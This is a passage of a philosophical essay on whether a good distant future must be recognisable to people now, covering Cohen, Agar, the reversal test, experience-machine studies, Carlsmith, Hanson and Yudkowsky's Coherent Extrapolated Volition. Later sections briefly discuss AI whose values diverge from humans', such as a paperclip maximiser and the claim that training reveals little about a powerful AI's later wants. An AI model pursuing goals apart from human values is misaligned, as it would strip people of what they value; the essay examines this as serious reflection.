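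This weaker requirement would allow even more alien futures, because people who enjoyed living in a strange society would meet it even if they had no view of what was good about their lives. By contrast, *The new internalism about prudential value* (2024) argues that existing versions of the requirement are too weak, since something can be suitably connected to a person's positive attitudes and still leave them alienated from it. If so, a person could find something to like in a future and still feel out of place there.

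Railton's requirement on a person's good may not extend to a society. A country that stops polluting a river for the sake of people born two centuries later may become better, even if no living citizen cares about the change. Railton sets moral value aside, so his claim does not cover such improvements. Where a society is good because of how its members' lives go, the requirement applies to each life separately. A beekeeper and a violinist can each care deeply about what they have without understanding what is good about the whole society.

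Most people in a distant future have also not been born yet, and the requirement ties their good to their own attitudes, not ours. A father who cannot bear chess can see that it is good for a daughter who loves it, and want her to have it. People now could similarly want strange lives for their descendants, as long as they expected the descendants to care about those lives for reasons that did not result from manipulation. The fit requirement therefore means that a good future must be recognisable to somebody at some time, most plausibly to the people who live in it. Only Rosati's version requires anything of people now, namely that they respect a standpoint.

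### Keeping what already exists

Someone might understand a better future perfectly well and still have a reason not to want it, because it would take the place of things that are worth keeping. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. His argument suggests the following one about utopia:

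1. A valuable thing that exists gives people a reason to keep it, over and above the amount of value it has.
2. A radically better future would replace many valuable things that exist now.
3. So people have some reason to resist that future, even though it would be better.

Cohen bases the first premise on two ways of valuing something apart from the amount or type of value it has. A person can value it as the particular thing it is. If a museum burned an old painting and replaced it with a slightly finer one, someone who loved the first would lose something the second could not restore. A person can also value a thing for its special relation to them, as someone might value their grandmother's chipped teapot. Cohen discusses a third idea more briefly, that people must accept some things as given and cannot, or should not, shape everything to suit themselves.

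Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* points out that the bias has limits. Suppose everyone agrees that an old town centre is worth 10 on some scale and its proposed replacement 12. Someone who wants to maximise value will demolish the old centre. Cohen could keep it, though he might give way if the replacement were worth 100. In a passage that Philosophy, et cetera (2008) quotes, he calls conservatism "an expensive taste", because conservatives sacrifice some value to keep things that have value.

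Someone who argues this way can grant that the new town centre would be better, and question only whether people have a reason to exchange the old one for it. Cohen's reason for keeping things applies to valuable things, such as a cathedral or a language, so it doesn't support keeping bad things such as malaria.

*Philosophy, et cetera* objects that Cohen turns a bias into a principle. People who love their families do not wish they had even better relationships with completely different people instead. The blog treats this as a sign that love distorts people's preferences, which is fortunate but not quite rational, and sees no basis for a general rule that existing things deserve to be preserved. A defender of Cohen could answer that valuing particular people is a large part of love, and that someone willing to exchange their children for slightly better ones would have misunderstood it.

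Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, shows how a person who cares only about producing the best outcome could explain many of Cohen's cases. An old thing may be valuable partly because of its history. If so, the town centre is worth more than 10, and keeping it may be best. On this view, historical significance is part of the total value, so a sufficiently good utopia could compensate for its loss.

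Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a more psychological explanation. People become attached to valuable things in their lives, and breaking an attachment is painful, so there is a reason to favour something people are attached to over something nobody is attached to yet. On this account, the reason would presumably weaken over generations, because people born after the old centre had gone would never have been attached to it. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) instead traces the reason to certain properties of the thing, or to the value that rests on them, which would directly warrant keeping it whether or not people were attached to it.

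If Cohen is right, people have a reason to keep whatever valuable things already exist. People in an alien utopia would have valuable things of their own, so they would have the same kind of reason not to exchange their world for ours. The argument therefore cannot show that the present is better, and Cohen does not use it that way. It also has little force against a future that adds to what exists without replacing it. Venice could survive on a planet whose other cities would make no sense to us. At most, the argument shows that people have some reason to want a future that contains valuable things they already know. It does not show that they must be able to understand the rest of that future.

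### Goods for a different kind of being

Nicholas Agar's argument about human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's abilities, comes closer to supporting the claim that people must be able to recognise a good future. In *Good Philosophical Advice about Enhancement*, he argues that advice about which enhancements are good for us should reflect what human beings typically value. He concludes that there can be too much enhancement, and that even if a small improvement benefits us, a larger one may not be better.

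If what matters is the life people typically value, the benefit of improving a person's memory could rise at first and then fall. Somebody who forgets fewer birthdays and learns languages more easily gains something that people ordinarily want. But remembering every second of every day might make them lose interest in reminiscing with friends and find talking to them tiresome.

Extended to utopia, the argument has these steps:

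1. What is good for human beings depends on what human beings typically value.
2. Radically enhanced beings would prize experiences that human beings do not typically value.
3. So those experiences need not be good for human beings, however much the enhanced beings prize them.

According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), Agar thinks it can be good for a person to reach the top of the human range or go slightly beyond it, but going far beyond it may not be. Veridical engagement is, roughly, imagining with some accuracy what it is like to do what someone else is doing. A weekend runner can do this with a marathon champion, which is part of why the champion's race is exciting to watch, but could not do it with a being that held a thousand conversations at once.

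Agar also worries about what the change does to a person's judgement. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truly Human Enhancement* recounts his comparison with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over the minds and bodies of sleeping people. He calls a change transformative if it alters how people evaluate their own experiences and achievements. Someone changed for the worse in this way might be unable to see the mistake, and so might never want to undo it. Their contentment would then not be evidence that they had chosen well. Agar accepts that some transformative changes, such as growing up, are not bad.

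One could deny premise 1. It is unclear why the values of a typical human being should decide what is good for an unusual one. Someone who cares about mathematics above everything, and would give up birthdays and gossip to understand it more deeply, seems to have a reason to want the larger mind. The premise may also be circular. If someone asks whether to remain human, it is not enough to answer that what human beings typically value suits human life.

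Another reply accepts premise 1 but argues that people typically value much change. Parents want their children to become adults, with interests that a child could not share. *Weak transhumanism* addresses Agar's fear that radically enhanced people would find their earlier experiences boring and irrelevant, splitting their identities in two. It recommends moderate enhancements as a way to reach the same result. Agar's objection would then apply to sudden change but perhaps not to gradual change, though gradual change will not satisfy someone who thinks the result itself is not good for humans.

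Bostrom's apes could have used the same reasoning to advise one another against becoming human. Agar could accept that this would have been good advice for an ape. Others will think this implication counts against the argument, and Bostrom argues that becoming posthuman could be very good for some people. Premise 3 is only that enhanced experiences "need not" be good for humans, so they could still be excellent for the enhanced beings. If most of the people in utopia were born enhanced, Agar's argument would give them no reason to regret it.

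His argument therefore applies to a narrow group, people alive now who expect to live in the future themselves. If what human beings typically value determines what is good for them, these people need the future to contain goods that someone with recognisably human values could appreciate, at least after an explanation. It doesn't follow that the lives of very different beings must meet this demanding test.

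### Whether people are only attached to the familiar

Cohen and Agar both favour something close to the way things are now. A critic will suspect status quo bias, an unjustified preference for an option because it is the existing one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to detect it. Its starting example is a hypothetical safe, affordable technology for increasing human intelligence, but the method applies equally well to human lifespan.

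Suppose Ana thinks it would be bad if people lived to 160 on average instead of 80. Bostrom and Ord would ask her whether it would be good for people to live to 40. If she thinks that would be bad too, she must believe that the present average is at or near the best possible point. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal test*, they argue that when something can take a wide range of values and few of them are even locally best, its actual value is unlikely to be one of those few. Ana should therefore explain why the present average is one of them, and if she cannot, she has reason to suspect herself of bias. They stress that people can often give such an explanation.

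Ana might answer that careers, marriages and pensions all assume lives of about eighty years, and that changing everything would be costly. To deal with answers of this kind, Bostrom and Ord add the double reversal test. *Reversal test*, an encyclopedia article, illustrates it with life expectancy, and a version with figures runs as follows:

1. A new disease will halve people's lives, from 80 years to 40. Doctors can cancel the effect with a treatment that doubles them. Ana wants everyone to have the treatment, which keeps the average at 80.
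2. Decades later, the disease dies out. People who keep taking the treatment will now live to 160. Ana does not want doctors to withdraw it.
3. Ana therefore prefers 160 to 80 in this situation, which suggests that the treatment would have been worth having even if there had never been a disease.

In the second step of the double test, the shorter life would require a change, so Ana's attachment to the status quo now favours the longer life. But the test may only shift the burden of changing from one option to the other. Ana might refuse to withdraw the treatment because people had by then planned for long lives and would be devastated to lose them, and she could still consistently think they should never have begun it.

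A follower of Cohen can say something similar. In the town centre example, the old centre is worth 10 and the new one 12. Suppose that what already exists deserves a premium of 5. The follower will not replace the old centre, because the gain of 2 is less than the premium. If the new centre had already replaced it, they would keep the new one. They resist change in both directions without believing that the old centre is the best possible, and their answers are consistent across both steps of the double test. Under the test, however, they must admit that their resistance was never evidence that the new centre was worse.

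In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel defends this kind of resistance. He opens with New Coke, the sweeter drink that replaced Coca-Cola's classic formula in 1985. Tasters had preferred it in blind tests, but many customers demanded the old drink back. Economists tend to call such behaviour irrational. Nebel argues that this charge is hard to sustain on subjective theories of rationality, which assess preferences without appealing to independent facts about what is worth wanting. Someone who prefers the old drink while it is on sale, but would have preferred the new one had it come first, need not hold conflicting preferences at any one time.

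He then considers an objective theory on which it is rational to be biased towards existing things of value, much as Cohen thinks. This would explain some convincing parts of ordinary morality and might justify status quo bias in some cases, but only towards existing things that are valuable. Someone who wanted to keep the present lifespan merely because it is the present one would still need to say what was valuable about it.

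Agar has a different answer to the reversal test. He can say that it is no coincidence if the best level of some ability is near the present human level, because human values developed among people with roughly those abilities. He could reply to the double test that people who had lived with radical enhancement for decades might refuse to give it up only because it had changed what they valued. But anyone could use that reply to reject any change that people later come to like, so Agar needs an independent way to tell when a change in values has made people worse judges.

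The test also works poorly for whole societies. An entry on the EA Forum recommends it for any decision about moving away from the status quo along a continuous dimension, such as lifespan. An alien society would differ from ours in many ways at once, often in kind rather than degree. Such a society has no identifiable opposite, so we can't ask whether people would reject that opposite too.

Experiments can get round this by changing which life people take to be the existing one. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give a person any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most readers do not want to plug in, and Nozick concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a study that reversed the scenario. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes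 to your door and explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program. In the version that the McConnell Center (2022) quotes, he apologises and says you were connected by mistake. You can stay in the machine, with your memory of the conversation erased, or return to your real life.

De Brigard gave three versions of the story to separate groups of 24 students. About 87% chose to stay in the machine when told that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, compared with 50% when told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco and 46% when told nothing about their real life. If people cared about reality as strongly as reactions to Nozick's story suggest, far more of the last two groups should have left. De Brigard suggested that people want to keep the life they have, whether it is inside or outside the machine.

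The groups were small. With only 24 people, a result of 46% is compatible with anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds of similar students wanting to stay, and the result differed from the millionaire group's by one student. Staying also doesn't necessarily show bias. The McConnell Center notes that the reversed story removes a common worry about Nozick's, that plugging in would mean abandoning people who depend on you. But anyone who leaves the machine has to give up what seem to be their friends and family for a life they know nothing about. Fear of the unknown would make people stay, and so would the kind of attachment that Cohen and Quigley defend.

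Dan Weijers later tried to remove the status quo altogether. He asked people to advise a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. A narrow majority chose the machine for him, while a large majority of those given Nozick's original story chose reality. This supports De Brigard's suspicion that the original reactions depend partly on which life people already have, though people may also be less strict about reality when choosing for someone else. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still gives status quo bias a large role, along with risk aversion, and adds that users of the virtual world Second Life find meaning there.

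The real and simulated lives in these experiments would both feel fairly familiar to the people living them, so the experiments cannot show how people would react to an alien society. But they do give people a reason to distrust their reluctance to exchange the life they know for a very different one. People could try imagining that they had always lived in the strange society and were now being offered a life in ours, with its cancers and wars.

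Bias in favour of the present affects Agar's argument most. Much of the argument's appeal comes from reluctance to become a very different kind of being, and some of that reluctance may come simply from already being human. Cohen's argument survives if existing valuable things deserve some preference, but it never implied that people must be able to recognise what is new. The fit requirement doesn't favour the present, since Samia's job fails it despite being very familiar to her.

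## What has to carry over from the present

A good future may have to retain something of the present, even if familiarity does not make it good. One proposal is that a utopia can take any form as long as it continues what people value. Its inhabitants might live in ways nobody today could follow, but for reasons people today share. How much change this proposal permits depends on what counts as form.

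At least five things can change between now and a distant future. Music provides an example of each:

- Circumstances are the conditions in which people live. They might live for a thousand years, or hear notes too high for human ears.
- Customs are the ways people do things. They might sing along at every concert, or think it rude to play a piece twice.
- Particular goods are the specific things people care about. The violin might disappear, and people might love some other instrument as much.
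- General values are what people care about in those things, such as beauty, skill or making something with friends.
- Standards of revision determine what people accept as a reason to change their values. Most people would accept that listening carefully to an unfamiliar kind of music is a good reason to start liking it, and that hypnosis is not.

A visitor from today could probably see the good in new circumstances, customs or particular goods once somebody explained which general values they served. If the general values had changed too, the visitor would have to go through the reasoning and experience that produced the new ones, and might find that reasoning sound. If the standards for revising values had also changed, even this might fail, because the visitor would not accept that the considerations behind the change were reasons for it. The proposal is most plausible if it lets general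 values change, but only by standards that people today could respect.

According to *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values*, human values do not divide neatly into ends and means. Its author belongs to a culture that hopes to transform human beings through technology, and is inclined to treat sex as a means to other things. In a culture with less technology and a warmer attitude to sex, the same person could not have distinguished sex from an end. People can also keep the same values but weigh them differently. *The Future of Values* describes someone evenly torn between selfishness and altruism, for whom new institutions could easily tip the balance. A society could therefore keep every value people have now and still make very different choices.

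### A world without science textbooks

*Eutopia is Scary* describes an imaginary world that illustrates these distinctions. People there hide science textbooks so as not to spoil the surprises, which is a change of custom. The change also removes a particular good, science as the public knowledge of humankind, an idea Yudkowsky loved. But the general value behind the custom, the pleasure of finding things out for oneself, is familiar to anyone who has avoided a spoiler.

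The custom also depends on circumstances. If doctors hid their textbooks today, patients would die. Yudkowsky says he leans towards a loud and scary future "so long as no one dies permanently". Secrecy would do far less harm in a world that met this condition.

People with the same general values could still disagree about the custom. One reader suggested treating textbooks like the walkthroughs that tell players how to finish a video game, and using them only when stuck. Yudkowsky asked the reader what he would do with a walkthrough of the rest of his life. The reader said he would use it to sort out his job and his finances, then lock it in a bank. He valued discovery, but he might still look up a cure for cancer, because he thought some things were worth a little cheating.

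Imagining this world also changed Yudkowsky's own attitudes in a deeper way. He began to think that personal competition might be a legitimate motive, an idea that would previously have left him "morally aghast". The comparison with spoilers does not justify this change, because the change concerns a general value. Whether he learned something depends on whether spending time in a seductive imaginary world is a good way to revise one's values.

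### Inheriting values and ways of revising them

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, gives a demanding version of the proposal. He thinks a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human "morals and metamorals" reliably and in detail. Metamorals are roughly what the list above calls standards of revision. He is still happy to imagine a galaxy of beings who look nothing like him even in their own imaginations, enjoy pleasures he cannot empathise with and pursue aims he could never understand, and he writes that this is "what the Future looks like if things go right".

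Yudkowsky's reason is that valuable things come into existence because somebody who values them acts to create them. He contrasts this with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would never reject this goal as pointless and choose a better one, because it would judge any new goal by how many paperclips would result. People do abandon old rules for better ones, but they use some higher criterion to decide what is better. He believes that the criterion for improving on human morals exists only in human brains, and that a future without it would be dull rather than mysterious and beautiful.

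A moral realist could reply that other minds might discover what is good without inheriting anything from humans. But those minds would also have to care about what they discovered, and the paperclip maximiser would not. A realist who accepts this would have to say that some of the right motives must carry over, though perhaps not a detailed set of human values.

Yudkowsky then imagines three minds, each with nearly all human values but missing one. The first never gets bored, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Yudkowsky thinks most possible minds would behave somewhat like this. A diner who cares only about getting the best dinner might try thirty restaurants and then always return to the best one. Exploring is useful to her only while she might find somewhere better. Humans also want novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of evolution.

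Another mind wants the feelings that go with achievement but does not care whether it achieves anything. It feels as though it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, when none of these things has happened. It gives itself the kind of experiences that Nozick's experience machine would supply. It can even feel that its life is full of novelty when nothing new happens.

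The remaining mind makes genuine discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible. He thinks that if it is, a universe containing only minds like this "might as well not be".

Not everyone would find these futures worthless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) that some of his friends accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of optimal experiences in a machine. Many of De Brigard's students would also have stayed in the machine. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good could see the mind without boredom as a triumph.

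The examples also involve removing a value completely. Carlsmith cites the AI researcher Katja Grace's observation that these are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different. In Forethought's multiplicative model, lowering one score from 1 to 0 reduces the total value to zero, but lowering it to 0.9 removes only a tenth of the value. Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim elsewhere. He imagines an exact, 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and says that the value of what an AI creates from it would fall rapidly as the description began to mutate. The three minds do not support that claim, because none of them has values that are only slightly off.

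### Concrete and sublime utopias

People today might find it hard to care about a distant future they could not understand, even if it inherited the right values. Carlsmith considered this problem in 2021, when he divided visions of utopia into concrete and sublime ones.

Concrete utopias describe life on a human scale. One of Carlsmith's friends hopes to "sit on the giant pile of pizza and play video games all day". Literary utopias are usually more ambitious, but their inhabitants tend to be ordinary humans who hold property in common or have freer sexual customs. Carlsmith objects to such places because they are too small, like the bananas that Bostrom's apes looked forward to, and not because they can sound unappealing. They leave out the possibility that people's capacities could improve dramatically.

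Sublime utopias emphasise how far the future lies beyond present understanding. Carlsmith compares two descriptions of heaven. In one, angels sing hymns and people are reunited with their families. In the other, heaven is eternal union with God in perfect love, which no finite mind can comprehend. The second description is less likely to be too narrow, and nobody can object to it because they dislike hymns. But it is also less exciting, just as hell is less frightening as "separation from God" than as torture. As a description becomes more sublime, it includes less of what people care about.

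Carlsmith finds a way between the two in Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008), which appeals to the best moments of the reader's own life. The method has three steps:

1. Remember a moment of joy, love or beauty that was far better than ordinary life.
2. Notice what had changed. Perhaps the world seemed more vivid, or another person mattered more, than you had known was possible.
3. Imagine going much further in the same direction.

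Bostrom tells the reader, "You have witnessed the potential for a higher life". He thinks people forget what those moments were like because everyday life covers them with what he calls "soot". Carlsmith values the moments as proof that life can be at least as good as anybody's best experience. He thinks it very unlikely that the human brain, which runs on about twenty watts, has reached the limit of how good life can be. He would extend this reasoning beyond intense experiences to the best moments in friendships and communities, and to the times when people have thought most clearly.

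The method gives a person some reason to want a future they cannot picture. A child who has loved one story has some idea of what having a whole library would be like, without knowing what is in the books. But the third step is an extrapolation, and it may fail. Being a little closer to a friend is usually good, but being so close that the two could no longer tell their thoughts apart might not be. Carlsmith's best guess about how he could be wrong is that human values may be too small for such improvements to matter to us. The method also cannot reach goods that have nothing in common with any experience so far, and he thinks there may be some.

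He is still inclined to believe that people would recognise utopia if they really understood and experienced it. They would find in it what had moved them in their first encounters with love or beauty, and this would feel like a kind of remembering. If he is right, people could find a future alien now and still endorse it on reflection.

If "really understood" includes coming to love what utopia offers, then of course anyone who really understood it would recognise it as good. The claim is informative only if a person could understand the future fully and still reject it. Carlsmith's talk of remembering suggests how this could happen. Someone who remembered loving music could ask whether a new activity gave them more of what they had loved in it, and might conclude that it did not.

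### How abstract the continuity can be

If what people value is described abstractly enough, almost any future continues it. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which the economist Robin Hanson put this problem to Grace. Someone who loves a song might not mind losing it as long as people still liked hip hop. They might then give up hip hop if people still liked music, and music if people still enjoyed something complex and difficult that rewarded skill. Hanson said he knew of no principle for deciding where to stop.

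If the song itself has to survive, almost no change is acceptable. If it is enough that somebody gets what they want, a galaxy of paperclips is acceptable, because a paperclip maximiser wants exactly that. The fit requirement does not determine where to draw the line between these extremes, since future people could care about the new activity as much as anyone now cares about the song.

Grace replied that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. Hanson doubted that they know what they value. He pointed out that people cannot easily tell whether they want profits in order to be liked or the reverse. Their past choices reveal little about what they would want in very unfamiliar situations, so they may not be able to say which of their values has to survive and which was only a means to it.

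We can draw a partial answer from Yudkowsky's three minds, though he did not design them for this purpose. A description of what must continue is too abstract if a worthless future could satisfy it. "Pleasant experiences" is too abstract for anyone who thinks the mind without boredom has wasted the universe. Adding variety to the description would exclude that mind, and real achievements would exclude the mind that only feels successful. Yudkowsky's description of a good future includes conscious beings who learn, make discoveries and choose freely. We could test this description by imagining a terrible society whose people do all of this, perhaps one where they freely choose to torment a small minority. The description would then need to include something about how people treat one another.

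This procedure can show that a description leaves something out, but not that it is complete. It also depends on judgements about which futures are worthless, so people who love simple pleasures will stop adding conditions sooner than Yudkowsky does.

### Whether people's values are close enough

The possibility of such disagreements is a problem for Yudkowsky's view. If small differences in values can ruin a future, one person's ideal world might be nearly worthless to another. Carlsmith develops this worry from a statistical argument known as extremal Goodhart. Two measures that agree well on ordinary cases can diverge when somebody searches a vast range of possibilities for the highest score on one of them. Two friends who like rich desserts may agree about every bakery in town, but if each could have whatever dessert in the universe best suited their own taste, one might choose pure sugar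 and the other pure butter.

Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander on how moral views that agree about ordinary cases can diverge at the extremes. A utilitarian and a religious believer agree that people should give to charity and should not steal from the poor. But at the extremes, Alexander suggests, utilitarianism recommends filling the universe with rats on heroin, while the religious view recommends singing songs of praise for ever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even very similar theories can diverge. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering, so their ideal would be an empty universe.

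Carlsmith's argument runs as follows:

1. Small differences in values make a future almost worthless if somebody with great power pursues those values to the limit.
2. People's values would still differ slightly after ideal reflection.
3. So a future that one person shaped in this way would be almost worthless to nearly everyone else.

The same reasoning implies that people should not trust their own future selves, because reading a book or falling in love could slightly change their values. Carlsmith does not accept these conclusions. He thinks many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, and he presents the argument to show what some common assumptions imply.

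One reply to this conclusion is to deny that small differences are so damaging. In a conversation that Lantz paraphrases, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he would be mostly fine with a civilisation that spread the values of China in 2000 BC across the galaxy, though he doesn't share them. He thinks this is because humans share a particular biology. Another reply is that people's values would converge after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended adequately.

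Current disputes about AI provide some evidence against both replies. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. On his account, they consider wonderful a future that he fears as a catastrophe. Both sides are human contemporaries, although neither has been through anything like ideal reflection.

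Perhaps no single set of values has to shape the whole future. In *Being Nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who use their money mainly to make paperclips. Their neighbours collect stamps or listen to noise music. By ordinary liberal standards this is acceptable, because people may do what they like with their own property if they do not harm others. On this view, norms for living with people who want different things are part of what has to carry over. Each group could then find most of the future pointless and still endorse the arrangement as a whole.

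These norms have limits. Nobody may torture a child at home, and Carlsmith thinks a similar limit will apply to the treatment of digital minds on a personal computer. The norms also don't determine who owns a galaxy that nobody has reached. Suppose a hundred groups divided the 20 billion reachable galaxies equally. Each would get 200 million, plenty for people who want good lives for themselves and their descendants. But a group that thought value grew in proportion to resources, and saw no value in what the others did, would get only 1% of what it wanted. Sharing the future therefore works much better for some values than for others.

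### Descendants with values of their own

Hanson (2023), in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, thinks that people who want their values to persist are unlikely to get what they want, with or without AI. He assumes that human cultures are very flexible, and that they have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years at rates that roughly follow technological and economic change. He also assumes that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years would now. People could live to see their descendants adopt values as foreign to them as those of the Middle Ages.

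He adds that most people in the past would have voted against most of the changes that followed if they had understood what was coming. If those changes were good on the whole, progress has depended partly on people not foreseeing it. A public that could see the future clearly might block one change after another until progress ended.

Hanson also doubts that people now have much right to decide what their descendants will be like. Lantz paraphrases him as saying that controlling them is neither feasible nor fair. Parents raise children to resemble them but let the children make some of their own choices. In his 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson notes that people teach children values but are often revolted by the idea of brainwashing them so thoroughly that they can no longer question what they learned. He is also wary of the concentrated power needed to stop people from creating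 descendants without officially approved values. And people's values may not deserve such protection. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, he says that people pick up much of what is in their minds hastily, from parents or films, and should doubt all of it.

These are good reasons not to fix customs or particular goods in advance, but weaker reasons not to pass on standards for revising them. A parent who teaches a child to weigh evidence and listen to other people influences her deeply, but also makes it easier for her to reject the parent's opinions. Brainwashing is objectionable largely because it takes this ability away. Yudkowsky's demand for detailed inheritance lies between fixing particular goods and passing on only standards of revision, since he wants descendants to start from human values but be able to revise them.

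Hanson expects some continuity. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that even AIs will be our descendants, because people are giving them tendencies to value things like laughter, love, art and liberty, which those AIs will pass on to the AIs they build. He compares fearing them to banning people from leaving Earth in case those in space eventually outnumber those who stay. He says natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, even very different ones.

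But what natural selection favours need not be good. He also defines descendants broadly, counting as "genes" whatever parts of a person, including culture, shape the behaviour of that person and their descendants. If any cultural inheritance is enough, an AI that had learned human languages but nothing about human kindness would qualify as a descendant. Hanson and Yudkowsky both accept that a good future could be very strange. They disagree mainly about whether the values that matter will pass to later generations without deliberate effort.

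Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, responds to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that training an AI reveals little about what it will want once it is more powerful. Hanson objects that their reasoning proves "way too much". Training and natural selection also change human descendants, so the same argument would imply that those descendants will kill anyone weaker than themselves and embody nothing of value. Some people had told him that AI differs because it might change faster, but he sees no reason to care about clock time rather than the number of events the beings involved live through. He also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, that training reveals nothing about later wants, and that descendants can be influenced only early on.

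Readers of the post disagreed about how predictable wants are. The book's examples include ice cream, which did not exist when human tastes evolved. Falk Lieder replied that a liking for it was predictable, because an animal that uses sweetness as a sign of nourishing food will respond to anything sweet enough. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism in this way. His examples are a reason to expect that particular future goods will be unfamiliar, but not, on their own, that they will be worthless, since people today can see what is good about poetry.

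Hanson's objection works best against the claim that any change is fatal. Yudkowsky could answer that human children start with human brains and grow up among people, so they inherit much that an AI might not. In a note added to his 2023 post, Hanson says people who give this answer cannot explain much about why humans would stay so similar. His strongest evidence is the variety of past cultures, but people in all of them have been capable of boredom, friendship and conscious experience, which are the kinds of things Yudkowsky fears losing.

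Hanson says that changes in values can be good when people check each step carefully enough, but he warns that much more change than this is very bad, even if the harm takes a long time to appear. According to the podcast The Trajectory, he also fears that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order. Competition between cultures can show which ones last, but to judge whether a lasting culture is also good, people need a standard besides survival, and they would have to get it from values they already hold.

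## Approval by a better-informed self

To judge whether a strange future is good, people could consult the values they would have if they understood more, and give little weight to how they react today. Philosophers have turned this idea into a general account of value:

X is valuable for A if and only if, and because, A would favour X after a specified idealisation.

An idealisation is a change meant to make A a better judge, such as learning the relevant facts or correcting mistakes in reasoning. X can be anything from a meal to a whole society. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire for it, but would love it after trying it. Their present indifference hardly shows that pineapple would do them no good.

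The words "and because" in the formula mean that the idealised person's attitude makes things good. Subjectivists accept this and realists reject it. A realist may agree that well-informed people favour good things, but will say they favour them because those things are already good.

John Stuart Mill had a version of the idea. He thought that people who have experienced two ways of living are the right people to ask which is better. In the 1950s Roderick Firth proposed an ideal observer who knows every relevant fact and has no personal stake. This observer is an impartial judge, not an improved version of A, and so might approve of a utopia that A would never endorse. Richard Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to relevant information, and Lewis required the person to imagine what they were judging as fully as possible.

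If the formula is right, the best future may baffle or repel people today and still be good by their lights, because their idealised selves would favour it. But this verdict depends on how people are idealised, since some change or other could make a person favour almost anything.

### What Fred would want

Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" specifies the idealisation in unusual detail, because he meant it as the initial goal of a very powerful AI. The AI would model people's minds and predict what they would want after certain improvements. He compares this to giving somebody new knowledge, letting them think for a year, and seeing what their opinions were after fifty more years of growing up. He lists the improvements in a series of clauses and uses the story of Fred, who asks for box A when the diamond is in box B, to illustrate only the first. A few additions to the story can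 illustrate the others.

The AI estimates what people would want if they "knew more". Fred would only have to learn where the diamond was, and his character and tastes could stay the same.

It also includes what they would want if they "thought faster". Suppose the boxes carry a riddle that reveals where the diamond is, and Fred would need a week to solve it. He already has all the facts, so the AI gives him the answer he would reach with more time. Yudkowsky stretches this clause to cover greater intelligence and even extra neurons. That is a large stretch, because Fred would plainly still be himself after another week of thought but might not be with a hundred times as many neurons.

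The AI then considers what people would want if they "were more the people we wished we were". Perhaps Fred wants the diamond mainly to keep it from Steve, and is ashamed of his envy. An idealised Fred would not feel this envy and might leave both boxes alone. The AI relies on Fred's own wish to be rid of his envy, so it doesn't need its own theory of which emotions are bad.

People also form their opinions with other people, so the AI's prediction assumes they "had grown up farther together". After years of argument with his neighbours, Fred might decide that the diamond should belong to the village. Yudkowsky does not want the AI to predict what Fred would become alone in a padded cell, but it could leave out social influences that people would judge not worth following, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

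The other clauses concern how to combine the results. Where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open. Where people's wishes conflict, it should consider how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky says that a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He gives no formula, but one could multiply the percentage of people by the strength of their preference on a scale from 0 to 1. A strength of 0.1 among the 60% would then score 6, and a strength of 0.9 among the 10% would score 9.

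People's wishes would also govern the method. If Fred would not want his envy counted, the AI would ignore it from the start. If humanity would prefer a different procedure, or none, the AI would replace or dismantle the one it began with.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky names three ways that extrapolating a wish can go wrong. "Spread" is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events nobody can foresee, there is no single answer to what he will want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he would refuse a banana when offered one but complain if he weren't offered one. "Distance" is the difficulty of explaining the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. It also depends on whether the steps of the extrapolation were firm.

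A wish can have great distance without any spread or muddle. Every well-informed version of Fred might want the same thing, consistently and for ever, while today's Fred finds it meaningless. This is the best case for an alien utopia. If people could come to appreciate a future after an explanation or a long education, their wish for it would be at short or medium distance, and the future would be only shocking or temporarily alien. If it remained incomprehensible to anyone still much like a present-day person, the wish would be at long distance.

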